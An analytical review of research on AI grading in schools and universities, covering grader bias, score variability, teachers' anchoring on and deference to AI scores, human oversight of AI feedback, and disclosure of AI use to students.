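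Heinrich and colleagues found small average differences between AI and human grading. They checked how well a student's score on one answer matched their performance on other questions, and found no significant difference overall between the two kinds of grading. In one class, however, a student who was one standard deviation stronger on the other questions gained about 5 percentage points more on an answer if AI graded it. Students asked for a human regrade of only 1.4 percent of answers, and slightly more often when a human had originally graded the answer. The only request that made much difference resulted from an instructor's copy-and-paste mistake. Students were about 2 percentage points more likely to call the feedback helpful if an instructor had graded at least one of their answers.

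An AI's grades can have the same average as the instructor's even if the AI treats some groups differently. In a hypothetical class of 80 native and 20 non-native English speakers, suppose the AI gives each native speaker 1 point more than the instructor would and each non-native speaker 4 points less. The class average doesn't change, because 80 × 1 = 20 × 4, but every non-native speaker loses 5 points relative to the native speakers. Complaints might not reveal this, since a student sees only one mark and can't tell that the instructor would have given a higher one.

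Heinrich and colleagues looked separately at first-generation college students and at students with lower admission test scores, but they report no results by race, gender or language. A modest gap would also have been hard to detect in the trials because instructors graded only about 370 of the answers. Perhaps 55 of those came from first-generation students, who made up 15 percent of the sample.

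### AI as a second grader

Heinrich and colleagues argue that AI grading is at least repeatable, because an instructor can rerun the same prompt on the same answer and get the same result. Olivos and colleagues' sociology study casts doubt on this. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both since superseded, transcribe and score 70 handwritten exams with six questions each. They ran each version of the task 100 times, and the scores varied between runs even when they lowered the setting that controls randomness.

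Averaging the 100 runs gave steadier scores. When the prompt included model answers, the AI totals correlated at .80 or higher with the human totals. Correlations on single questions varied much more, from .45 to .87. On one 2-point question, GPT-4o mini gave an average of 0.69 points more than the human grader.

Olivos and colleagues don't recommend replacing the instructor. They suggest using AI to find exams that deserve another look. One subtracts the human score from the AI score for every exam, then calculates the average difference and its standard deviation. An exam needs rereading if its difference falls outside

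average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation

If AI scores were 1 point higher than the instructor's on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the limits would be about −0.6 and 2.6. An exam that the AI scored 3 points higher than the instructor did would get a second reading. The average 1-point difference wouldn't trigger a review, because the limits already allow for it.

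This method could catch a tired instructor's mistake, but it is poorly suited to finding bias against a group. An instructor who took half a point off every non-native speaker's exam would probably push few of those exams past the limits. The limits also widen when the two graders disagree more, so the method flags roughly one exam in twenty whether the marking is good or bad. If the AI shares the instructor's bias, that bias creates no disagreement to flag. Olivos and colleagues did not examine students' backgrounds but suggest that others do.

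### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A student who has eight teachers over several years will probably meet some strict ones and some generous ones, whose errors can partly cancel out. If one AI grader marks all the work, it can misread that student's writing the same way every time. This is a serious argument for leaving grading to teachers, but if most teachers marked a group a little low, having more of them would not correct that bias.

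Suppose, using invented figures and normally distributed errors, that teachers mark a group's essays 0.5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between teachers, while an AI grader marks each essay 2 points too low. On a single essay, about 35 percent of students would lose more than 2 points with a randomly chosen teacher and so would do better with the AI. Averaged over eight teachers, only about 14 percent would lose that much. The AI's bias is therefore a greater disadvantage in a grade average than on a single exam, where a student has no chance to make up for a strict marker. If the AI's average error were 0.5 points, like the teachers', it would be the better choice in both cases for anyone who wants to avoid a large loss.

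Real AI errors vary more than this, because scores differ between runs and teachers use different prompts. Averaging several runs removes some of the random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. When many schools use the same model, changing schools may not help the student either.

An AI grader is much easier to check for bias than a teacher. A researcher can't show one teacher the same story twice with different names without revealing what is being tested, which is partly why Quinn needed 1,549 teachers. An AI grader can score both versions of thousands of essays in separate sessions. The larger sample also makes the comparison more precise. If the errors in individual marks have a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing 30 of one teacher's essays from each of two groups gives a margin of error of about 2 points. With 3,000 essays from each group, the margin falls to 0.2.

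If a test shows that the AI is biased, a fix would reach every student at once. But someone has to run the test, which requires data on students' backgrounds and reference marks that are themselves fair, and the school may have no power to change the software. The test also has to be repeated when the company replaces the model. Schools can correct teachers' marks to some extent too. Dagorn and colleagues think differences in leniency may be partly predictable, so a school could add 3 points to the marks of a teacher who is usually 3 points stricter than the rest. That would make grades more comparable between classes, but it wouldn't help students whom the teacher marks down because of who they are.

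### A trial that changes the name and the AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial to test whether AI makes teachers' own grading more equal. The plan is for 3,000 teachers each to mark one real student's handwritten answers, with the name on the work varied at random. A thousand teachers mark without AI, a thousand can use an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand get a specially trained assistant, which gives fair advice to half of them and harsh advice to the other half.

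The main comparison is between the score gaps that teachers with and without AI show between names. If teachers without AI gave one name 2 points more than another for the same answers, and teachers with AI gave it 0.5 points more, AI would have narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The harsh assistant allows a further test of whether teachers resist its advice for a student with one name but accept it for a student with another. Two of the three researchers have already found that teachers are less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they think it came from AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

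The trial was due to end in July 2026, and no results appear to be public as of early December. A finding of no effect would not rule out a small one. If teachers' marks for the same answers have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, and the trial splits each group evenly between two names, access to the chatbot would have to change the gap between the names by about 1.8 points to be statistically significant. The bias that Sahlström and Silliman found in Finland would be smaller than that on many exams.

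## Do teachers catch the AI's grading errors?

Teachers catch some of the AI's grading errors, but often correct them only partway. In one large experiment, teachers saw a suggested score that was three points too high or too low, along with a checklist showing which answers were right. Their own grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. When the suggested score was too low, they left slightly more of the error in place if they thought the score came from AI. Graders in real courses change the AI's judgments, but studies of those courses don't show what share of the errors they catch.

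### A wrong score and a checklist

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an online experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own field, such as math or Ancient Greek, and a checklist that marked each of the five answers correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grader. No AI had scored the work, though the researchers had checked that GPT-4o made similar mistakes.

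The teachers then gave their own grades. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each grade was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised a harsh 5 to 7 had a gap of 1. The average gaps were as follows:

| Suggested score of 5 | Fair grade | Gap, colleague's score | Gap, AI's score | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
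|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers who followed the checklist would have had a gap of zero. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested score, and the gaps were large under both labels. They are probably right, but no teachers graded the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggested score of 5 changed their grades. Some teachers may have given partial credit for wrong answers, for example, which could explain why the gaps were larger for the weak work.

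People don't always anchor on an initial number. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a randomized trial in which reviewers scored a research paper, then revised their scores after seeing a better version of it. Their revised scores were about the same as those of reviewers who had seen only the better version. But those reviewers were revising their own scores, whereas a teacher reviewing an AI's grading starts from the AI's score.

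### What the AI label added

The suggested score was always 5, so any difference between the two labels shows deference and not just anchoring. For harsh scores, the gap was 1.38 points under the colleague label and 0.30 points (22 percent) larger under the AI label. An effect of this size would result if one teacher in ten kept the 5 when it came from the AI but would have given the fair 8 had it come from a colleague.

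The 0.30 estimate compares teachers in the same county and subject, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, experience and how leniently they had graded an earlier exercise. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14 percent, and adjusting for county and subject alone gives 0.26. Because teachers saw randomly assigned labels, all three are reasonable estimates of the effect, and the widely quoted 22 percent is the largest.

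Teachers' deference to AI was therefore a smaller problem than the errors they left in place whether a score was labeled as the AI's or a colleague's. If they had treated the AI's harsh score as they treated a colleague's, their grades would still have been about 1.4 points off.

For lenient scores, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. They say teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", but the estimate is too imprecise to show this. Its interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so teachers may have deferred to a lenient AI as much as to a harsh one, or corrected its scores considerably better than a colleague's. In a model that combined the lenient and harsh scenarios, the difference between them was significant. Whether the error is lenient or harsh therefore probably matters, but how much is uncertain.

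### Why a harsh AI score might survive

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the score from −5 to +5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and comprehension. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For perceived ability, the analysis multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's effect on the gap. In the harsh scenario, this path accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30 points, or 73 percent, and the path through perceived responsibility accounted for 47 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the ratings overlap, so ability and responsibility can't be treated as separate causes.

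Goulas and colleagues explain the result by saying that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, which led teachers to leave its harsh score alone. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague on average, in both scenarios. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose the AI label lowers the ability rating by 1 point, and each extra point of perceived ability widens the gap by 0.2 points. The path through ability is then

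−1 × 0.2 = −0.2

which would mean that doubts about the AI's ability made teachers correct it more. Goulas and colleagues found a negative path like this for lenient scores. A positive path, like the one they found for harsh scores, needs both numbers to have the same sign. Either the AI seemed more able once the analysis adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, or teachers who thought less of the grader also corrected it less. The second possibility would not be deference to competence at all.

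Another weakness is that teachers rated the grader after deciding whether to change its grade. A teacher who had left the 5 alone might have rated the grader's ability highly to justify that choice. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive.

The ratings also fit another explanation, which the experiment didn't test. Teachers thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on whether it was lenient or harsh. Perhaps they corrected a harsh colleague more firmly because the harshness seemed careless or unkind, and saw the AI's 5 as the product of an impersonal rule.

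The teachers' dislike of AI grading did not protect the students. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on the same scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

### Younger and more confident teachers

In the harsh scenario, the AI label clearly affected teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's or doctoral degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). It had little detectable effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and math teachers, or those less confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that younger, more educated and more confident teachers were the least likely to challenge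 a harsh AI grade.

The result is a reason not to assume that confident users of AI make good checkers, but it doesn't show that they are the worst. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant one in another doesn't mean that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues warn that the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The figures also compare the two labels within each group. For example, if older teachers left a gap of 1.7 points under both labels, the label would have no effect on them, but they would still correct the AI worse than younger teachers with a gap of 1.6.

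The sample was also older and more highly educated than Greek teachers in general. The task was unusually easy because the checklist revealed the answer. In ordinary grading, a teacher has to find the error before deciding whether to correct it. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity and fatigue could make teachers rely more on AI or more on their own judgment.

### What this could mean for biased scores

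The experiment included no information about who the student was, so it can't show whether teachers correct biased scores, or whether they correct errors more readily for some students than for others. Any conclusion about bias is an inference until there are results from *Teacher Biases and AI*, the trial that varies the student's name.

The most likely problem is that teachers won't notice a small bias. The suggested scores in Greece were wrong by 30 percent of the scale, while the group gaps measured in AI graders mostly range from 1 to 7 percent. A gap that small can come from a few large errors or many small ones. Suppose an AI grader takes 3 points off one in ten English learners' exercises, which lowers the group's average by 0.3 points. If teachers correct these errors as well as the Greek teachers did, about 0.16 points of the gap will remain. If the AI instead takes 0.3 points off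 every English learner's exercise, the gap is the same size, but few teachers would change an individual grade by 0.3 points, so most of the gap would probably remain.

Compression raises a similar problem. An AI grader that gives a 5 both to work worth an 8 and to work worth a 2 makes the same two errors as in the experiment. If nearly all of the teachers' remaining errors leaned toward the suggested score, those who saw the AI label gave the strong work about 6.4 and the weak work about 3.8. After review, work that deserved to be 6 points apart would be only 2.6 points apart. A group with many strong students would lose the most.

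Teachers may also have good reasons to change a suggested score that are unrelated to its accuracy. In survey comments, the Greek teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and missed lessons, and one asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. AI usually lacks such information. But a teacher who raises some students' grades out of sympathy may overlook others in similar trouble, so overriding the AI more often doesn't necessarily make grades fairer.

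### What teaching assistants changed in a real course

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested a tool called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote a first and a final draft of two essays, and each teaching assistant marked one assignment with AI suggestions and the other without.

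FeedbackWriter ran on GPT-4o and worked through a detailed rubric one item at a time. One item required students to explain that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. The tool highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. An assistant could reverse the judgment with a click. The comment boxes started empty, so students saw only comments that an assistant had inserted or written.

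The assistants reversed 11.3 percent of the AI's judgments, or about three per essay, and kept the rest. Whether they reversed enough depends on how many of the AI's judgments were wrong. Lu and colleagues had one expert mark 60 essays on the same rubric, and GPT-4o agreed with 84.6 percent of the expert's 2,100 judgments. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with about 86 percent.

If the expert was always right and these rates held throughout the course, 1,000 AI judgments would contain about 154 errors, and the assistants would have changed 113 judgments. At best, every change fixed an error, and the assistants caught nearly three-quarters of the errors and missed 41. But if only 80 of the changes fixed errors and the other 33 made correct judgments wrong, the final marking would contain 107 errors, 74 that the assistants missed and 33 that they introduced. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the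 assistants' changes with the expert's judgments, so we can't tell from the trial which case is closer to the truth.

Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* says the corrections underscore the importance of human oversight. They do show that the assistants stepped in regularly. Lu and colleagues treat the 88.7 percent agreement as support for the AI's accuracy. But deference would also produce high agreement, and these figures don't distinguish judgments that an assistant carefully checked from those the assistant left alone.

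The assistants reversed 4.7 judgments per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer rubric that made the AI more accurate. That is plausible, but different assistants worked with the AI on the second assignment, and they may have checked it less closely.

In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgments before looking at the AI's. They found the AI tended to be too strict. They preferred this to leniency because a wrongly reported problem is easier to check than one the AI never mentions. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," one said. This fits the larger gaps for lenient scores in Greece, though it is the assistants' impression rather than a count of missed errors.

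Assistants with AI suggestions also gave more consistent scores than those without. The AI may have helped them apply the rubric, as several of them believed, or they may all have anchored on its suggestions, in which case they would have shared its mistakes. The AI saved them no time, which suggests that they still read the essays.

The benefits for students are also uncertain. Final drafts improved about 5 points more, out of 100, after AI-assisted comments, but GPT-4o scored those drafts with the same process that had produced the suggestions. People graded a later test without knowing which students had received AI-assisted comments, and the two groups did about equally well.

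These were favorable conditions for catching errors. The assistants had earned top grades in the course, trained for a semester in giving feedback, and met weekly to agree on standards. A schoolteacher with 120 essays and a vague rubric would probably catch fewer errors.

### What teachers report from their classrooms

The 19-teacher pilot of Colleague AI is closer to ordinary school conditions but provides weaker evidence. Tian and colleagues report that teachers edited comments, clarified grades and did not treat the AI's output as final. One engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant who makes a first pass before the teacher decides. But these are the teachers' own accounts, and the study doesn't report how many of the AI's scores teachers changed.

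The errors the teachers described, such as scores out of the wrong total, were often easy to see. A 6 on an essay that should have gotten an 8 looks normal, and a teacher who missed the error could not have reported it. The teachers had also volunteered for the pilot and met every week to discuss the software, so they may have paid it more attention than most teachers would.

Checking also takes time. A math teacher in the pilot said that the AI saved time only if its comments matched what the teacher would have written, because otherwise the teacher had to redo the work. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied a machine learning course at Princeton with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Their tool showed a draft comment only after the teaching assistant had graded the answer, so it couldn't influence that first grade. With a draft, teaching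 assistants spent about 11 seconds longer per answer, but were 10.8 percentage points more likely to give the student any feedback. Some used the drafts to check that they had understood the student's answer. The study didn't measure whether this led them to correct any grades.

### Overriding an AI that was right

Graders can overrule the AI often without catching its errors. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied 697 applications to a nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools in Ghana. Evaluators scored the applicants' essays from 1 to 5 against a rubric. In one version of the process, they recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then gave a final one. They overrode GPT-4 in most cases.

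Applicants chosen by evaluators with AI help were not significantly more likely to be hired than those chosen by evaluators alone. When GPT-4 alone decided who got an interview, hiring success rose by about 11 percentage points, or 73 percent. The interviewers didn't know how anyone had been selected, so they couldn't have favored GPT-4's choices. By this measure, many of the overrides made the selection worse.

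One reason may be that the evaluators considered whether applicants had used AI, which the rubric didn't mention. About 60 percent of applicants had relied on an LLM to write their essays, and evaluators were about 25 percent less likely to follow GPT-4's grade on those essays. A teacher might likewise mark down an essay that sounds like a chatbot wrote it, even if the AI grader has scored its content correctly.

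The result means that a school can't judge its review process by how often teachers change the AI's scores. A high rate may reflect careful checking, stubbornness or a poor AI grader, and a low rate may reflect deference or a good AI grader. To tell these apart, someone has to compare the scores before and after review with a trustworthy mark for the same work. The result doesn't show that schools should let AI grade alone, because success in a job interview isn't the same as a fair mark for schoolwork.

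### Do explanations help teachers find errors?

If the AI gives reasons for its score, a teacher might notice when the reasons are bad, but might also be persuaded by them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of people answering questions with an LLM's help, found that explanations made people rely on its answers more, including the wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself.

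A different test had a better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI's answers. Adding an explanation written by an LLM raised the share of correct AI answers that people accepted from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and the share of wrong ones they corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. Even with explanations, people did not correct more than half of the AI's errors.

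The AI's explanations may help people catch its errors less in grading than on the LSAT. An LSAT question has one right answer, which a careful reader can work out from the text and use to spot a faulty explanation. A comment like "The argument lacks depth" is much harder to refute, and a teacher who has just read it may start to see a lack of depth in the essay.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial to test explanations on teachers directly. They hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and have each grade several short pieces of student work. Some pieces would come without an AI score, some with only a score, and some with a score, details of the task or rubric, and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI's scores would be wrong, so the trial could show whether explanations help teachers reject bad scores or just make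 them accept more scores, right or wrong. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

Until there are results, explanations that a teacher can check against the essay are probably the most promising. When FeedbackWriter's judgment differed from their own, some assistants read the sentences it had highlighted, and the text around them, to see which judgment was right. Checking the essay this way could also help teachers catch some biased scores. Suppose an AI grader marks down an English learner's essay for its phrasing, but the explanation it gives is that the reasoning is unclear. A teacher who also finds the phrasing awkward may agree. If the explanation has to identify which point is missing, the teacher can look for it and may find that the student made it in imperfect English.

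## Who gains and who loses authority over the grade?

Teachers usually keep the final decision when AI helps to grade, but others gain influence over it. The company that makes the software shapes the criteria, and school managers decide how much time teachers have to check the AI's work. Teachers can also gain power over students, because they can use AI without saying so or cite it to defend a decision. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, small surveys and single cases, which show how authority can shift but not how often it does.

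### What students imagined

Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, asked students and recent graduates in China and Australia to finish stories about Charlie, a student whose university has installed software that reads students' faces, tracks their eyes and builds a profile of each student. The software also marks homework, predicts who will fail and alerts teachers. Han and colleagues analyzed 65 stories and found no substantive differences between the two countries.

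Many participants wanted the teacher to be able to overrule the AI. In one story, a professor notices that a student with a mediocre AI rating has done very well on the exam, so he asks the student to explain and considers re-marking the work.

Other stories were less hopeful about the teacher's independence. One participant compared a low predicted grade to a "verdict before trial", because the teacher might form an opinion before properly assessing the student. In another story, a professor has already decided to refuse a student's request for a higher score. He then cites the system's data, and feels more justified because the decision now rests partly on "an outside, unbiased, 3rd party". The AI hasn't changed his decision, but the student now has to dispute the system's data as well as the professor's judgment.

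That defense works best if the student also believes the AI is neutral, and many participants seem to have believed it was. Only three said the AI itself might be biased, while others expected it to stop teachers from favoring certain students. Some of the imagined students use the system for their own ends. One exaggerates his difficulties so the software will send the teacher to help him, and another gets his classmates to look bored so a lecturer who only reads out slides will improve.

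The study is better evidence of what students fear than of what teachers do. Participants imagined a future classroom, and the scenarios were mostly about monitoring behavior, with little about grading. Han and colleagues accept that words like "monitoring" may have made the stories more negative. Both stories about professors handling a disputed score came from participants with teaching experience, who may have known how such conversations go.

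### Who defines good work

Part of the standard an AI grader applies can come from the software even when the teacher supplies a rubric, as the engineering teacher in the Colleague AI pilot found.

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. They sorted the teachers by how much of each task they would give to AI:

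| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | AI draft or more | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Feedback on student work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The teachers let AI produce material but kept control of what students were supposed to learn. Those who explained when they would accept AI marking wanted to give the AI a rubric or other criteria first. A computer science teacher said that even when short of time, he would not use AI to mark anything beyond multiple-choice questions unless it had the full rubric.

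Teachers had reason to be careful about standards. One teacher had AI write a 12-question test and found that only three or four matched the textbook. A physics teacher warned that ChatGPT is "not an O-level teacher" (O-levels are exams usually taken at about 16) and explains topics in far more depth than the syllabus requires. An AI grader that required the same depth could mark down an answer that was complete for the course.

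Supplying a rubric doesn't give the teacher full control over the grade, because somebody still has to interpret it. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) had ChatGPT grade undergraduates' programming projects with the rubric that teaching assistants had already used. In one case, the AI and the teaching assistant disagreed about what counted as a "major mechanic". A teacher can settle such a question by rewriting the rubric, but only after noticing the disagreement. A new version of the model may also interpret the same words differently.

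### The first score and the time to check it

The AI's first score can keep the final grade close to it, as the Greek experiment with wrong scores suggests. How much teachers can do about this depends partly on how much time they have.

Governments and schools often promote AI as a way to mark faster. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that England's Department for Education said AI could cut teachers' workload, and that the government pledged an extra £1 million to speed up development of marking and feedback tools. In the United States, only a minority of teachers are directly encouraged to grade with AI. Malek Ash and Senseman found that among teachers with some guidance on AI grading, 36 percent said it encouraged them to use AI and 10 percent said it discouraged them. Most teachers had no such guidance, so these groups make up about 15 percent and 4 percent of all teachers.

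The interviews in Pakistan suggest how pressure to use AI could build. One private school gave a biology teacher a monthly award for using AI in lesson planning. A government-school math teacher had classes of 50 to 70 students and lost a month of lessons to other duties, such as polio campaigns and elections. This teacher used AI sparingly but expected that colleagues returning to such a backlog would stop considering whether AI's effects were good or bad.

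AI could lead schools to raise marking loads, though the evidence here doesn't prove that it has. Suppose a teacher takes ten minutes to mark each of 120 essays, or 20 hours in all. If the school buys an AI grader and then expects the job to take five hours, the teacher has two and a half minutes per essay. That is enough time to approve a score but probably not to read a long essay carefully and decide whether the score is right.

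### Answering for the AI's score

A teacher who uses AI to grade still has to explain the grade. *Artificial intelligence as a catalyst for transformative assessment* (Vinci, Agrati and colleagues) surveyed 662 trainee teachers at two Italian universities in spring 2025. The trainees rated their comfort with AI tools at 6.04 out of 10, but their trust in AI to support assessment at 4.83. A common complaint in their written answers was "I do not know how it decides".

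Vinci and colleagues' figures are weak evidence for their conclusion that trust in AI depends on whether teachers feel supported and not on their training. Trust still correlated moderately (.36) with how well trainees thought their courses prepared them to work with AI. The stronger correlation, with "support", comes from asking whether AI can support assessment, which is nearly the same as asking whether trainees trust it to do so.

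A teacher who can't explain the AI's score can replace it, but this takes subject knowledge as well as time. One of the teachers in Pakistan, who had taught science for 17 years, failed twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. A teacher grading work on an unfamiliar topic might not notice a bad AI score, and could do little more than repeat the AI's reasons to a student who questioned it.

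### One project, two grades

Students may also face two opinions of their work. In a study by Riahi and colleagues, 27 students saw grades and feedback on their final project from both a teaching assistant and ChatGPT. Sixty percent thought the teaching assistant's assessment was fairer, even though ChatGPT had given them higher grades, while 57 percent found ChatGPT's feedback clearer. With so few students, each figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided.

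The written comments are more informative. The AI gave one team 29 out of 68 and marked several features as missing that the students were confident they had included. Another student thought the AI was fairer because it pointed to specific examples in the code when deducting points. A third preferred the assistants because they "understand my effort and improvement". Grading on that basis may be kinder, but it isn't obviously fairer to a student who started out strong.

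The AI's grades came after the official ones and didn't count. If a teacher had received the 29 as a proposed grade, the team would have had to convince the teacher that the AI had missed the team's work. But a second grade can help a student, because a large gap between the two grades is a good reason to ask for another look. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the student sees both grades or only the final one.

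Teachers may end up explaining a judgment they didn't make, as in the Colleague AI pilot when praise came with low scores. The teachers described in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) saw these conversations as a chance to reinforce their lessons rather than a burden.

### AI that students don't know about

Teachers can also gain power over students by using AI without telling them. The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* describes Marie, a 22-year-old who got an A for an essay in an online anthropology course at Southern New Hampshire University. In the comments section, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT that included the grading rubric and a request for "really nice feedback". The essay may well have deserved an A, but without that mistake, Marie would have taken the comments as her professor's opinion and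 had no reason to ask whether the professor had read her essay.

Undisclosed AI use can upset students even when no grade is involved. According to Fortune (2025), a student at Northeastern University filed a formal complaint and asked for a tuition refund after finding signs of ChatGPT in a professor's lecture notes. The professor later acknowledged the need for transparency.

The best available figures on disclosure cover what educators think is necessary, not what they do. Langreo's *Should Teachers Disclose When They Use AI?* (2024) reports on a spring 2024 survey of 1,183 US teachers, principals and district leaders, in which 80 percent said there was no need to tell students or parents about using AI to plan lessons. Edutopia's *What Worries Me About Teachers' Use of AI* (2026) adds that 48 percent said the same about grading and feedback. Many educators therefore saw more need for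 disclosure in grading than in lesson planning.

Some of these educators compared AI to a calculator, or pointed out that they edit what it writes. The calculator comparison works better for lesson planning than for grading, because a calculator doesn't interpret a student's argument and two calculators won't disagree about its quality. Editing is a stronger defense, as long as the teacher has also read the student's work. Tian and colleagues quote a tenth-grade English teacher in the Colleague AI pilot who told the AI to write "one paragraph in teacher voice". That instruction may make a comment easier for a student to understand, but it also makes it harder to tell who wrote the comment.

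Not all students object to the AI itself. An Ohio high school senior told Langreo that he would want to know if a teacher used AI but wouldn't think less of the teacher. The English teacher writing in Edutopia found that students were most frustrated by teachers who used AI while forbidding students to use it, which one sophomore called hypocritical. The student Farooq and colleagues interviewed accepted feedback in the AI's words if it reflected the teacher's own reading, but not if the teacher had pasted it in without reading it.

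Teachers who tell students they used AI take a risk. One of the teachers in Pakistan said he would always tell them, while another expected students to dismiss the feedback as useless. Several government-school teachers refused to use AI to mark quizzes, even those with answer keys, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort. Farooq and colleagues suggest that teachers say what they checked and changed. Students could then tell which comments the teacher had reviewed, if the teacher's account was true.

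### Does explaining the grader win students over?

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in an introductory computer science course at a US university. Students explained in plain English what pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded the explanations. All the students knew that an AI was grading them. The researchers told 81 of them how the grader had been tested and how accurate it was on each question, and told the other 74 nothing more.

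| Statement (−2 = disagree, 2 = agree) | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| I would like this grader to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like this grader to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. It may not mean much, because the explanation described the grader as about as accurate as a human, and some students may have repeated what they had read. Students who read the explanation were also no more willing to have the AI grade their exams.

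Both groups were already fairly willing, however, which is surprising given how skeptical students were in earlier studies. Orgill and colleagues think the course may be the reason, since its students were used to automated grading, staff checked the results on exams, and students could appeal. Students may care less about how an AI grader works than about whether a person will correct its mistakes. The trial can't confirm this, because every student was in the same course.

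### The teacher who turned off automatic return

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, engineering teacher Steven Swanson (2026) describes returning from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments. He built an AI grader that could mark work against his rubric and return the grade and comment on his behalf before he had seen either.

Then a student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment. Swanson had neither written nor read the comment. It was accurate and had helped the student, but Swanson thought students shouldn't receive a judgment as their teacher's when the teacher hadn't made it. In April 2026 he removed automatic return. The AI still drafts every grade and comment, but he now reviews them all before students see them.

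Swanson's review restores his authority over the grade only if he actually checks the work. He says that review has to mean comparing the work with the rubric, not glancing at a score and clicking approve. Reviewing 450 assignments takes two and a half hours at 20 seconds each, and 15 hours at two minutes each. Swanson doesn't say how long his review takes or how often he changes the AI's grades.

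Swanson hadn't expected his students to find it easier to dispute a grade, but they will tell him that "the AI got this wrong" long before they will tell him that he did. The AI has sometimes docked points because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page or the writing was too faint to read, and when students complained, he gave the points back. Both Swanson and the professor who used AI to justify a refusal have AI as an intermediary with their students, but only Swanson will look at the work again.

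Student complaints can't replace checking, though. Students have little reason to report a grade that is too high, and Orgill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which students were less likely to notice a mistake when the grader marked a wrong answer as correct. Swanson's students also know that he built the tool and can fix it. A teacher who uses a commercial product may be less willing to admit its mistakes, or less able to do anything about them.

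### When sharing authority helps

A teacher who gives up some authority over grades may have used it badly. Several participants in Han and colleagues' study hoped that AI would give every student equal attention, including quiet students who seldom ask for help. Their hope is reasonable, since teachers sometimes mark students differently for the same work. But an AI grader limits favoritism only if it is fairer than the teacher and the teacher can't easily ignore it. The second condition conflicts with the usual demand that the teacher have the final say.

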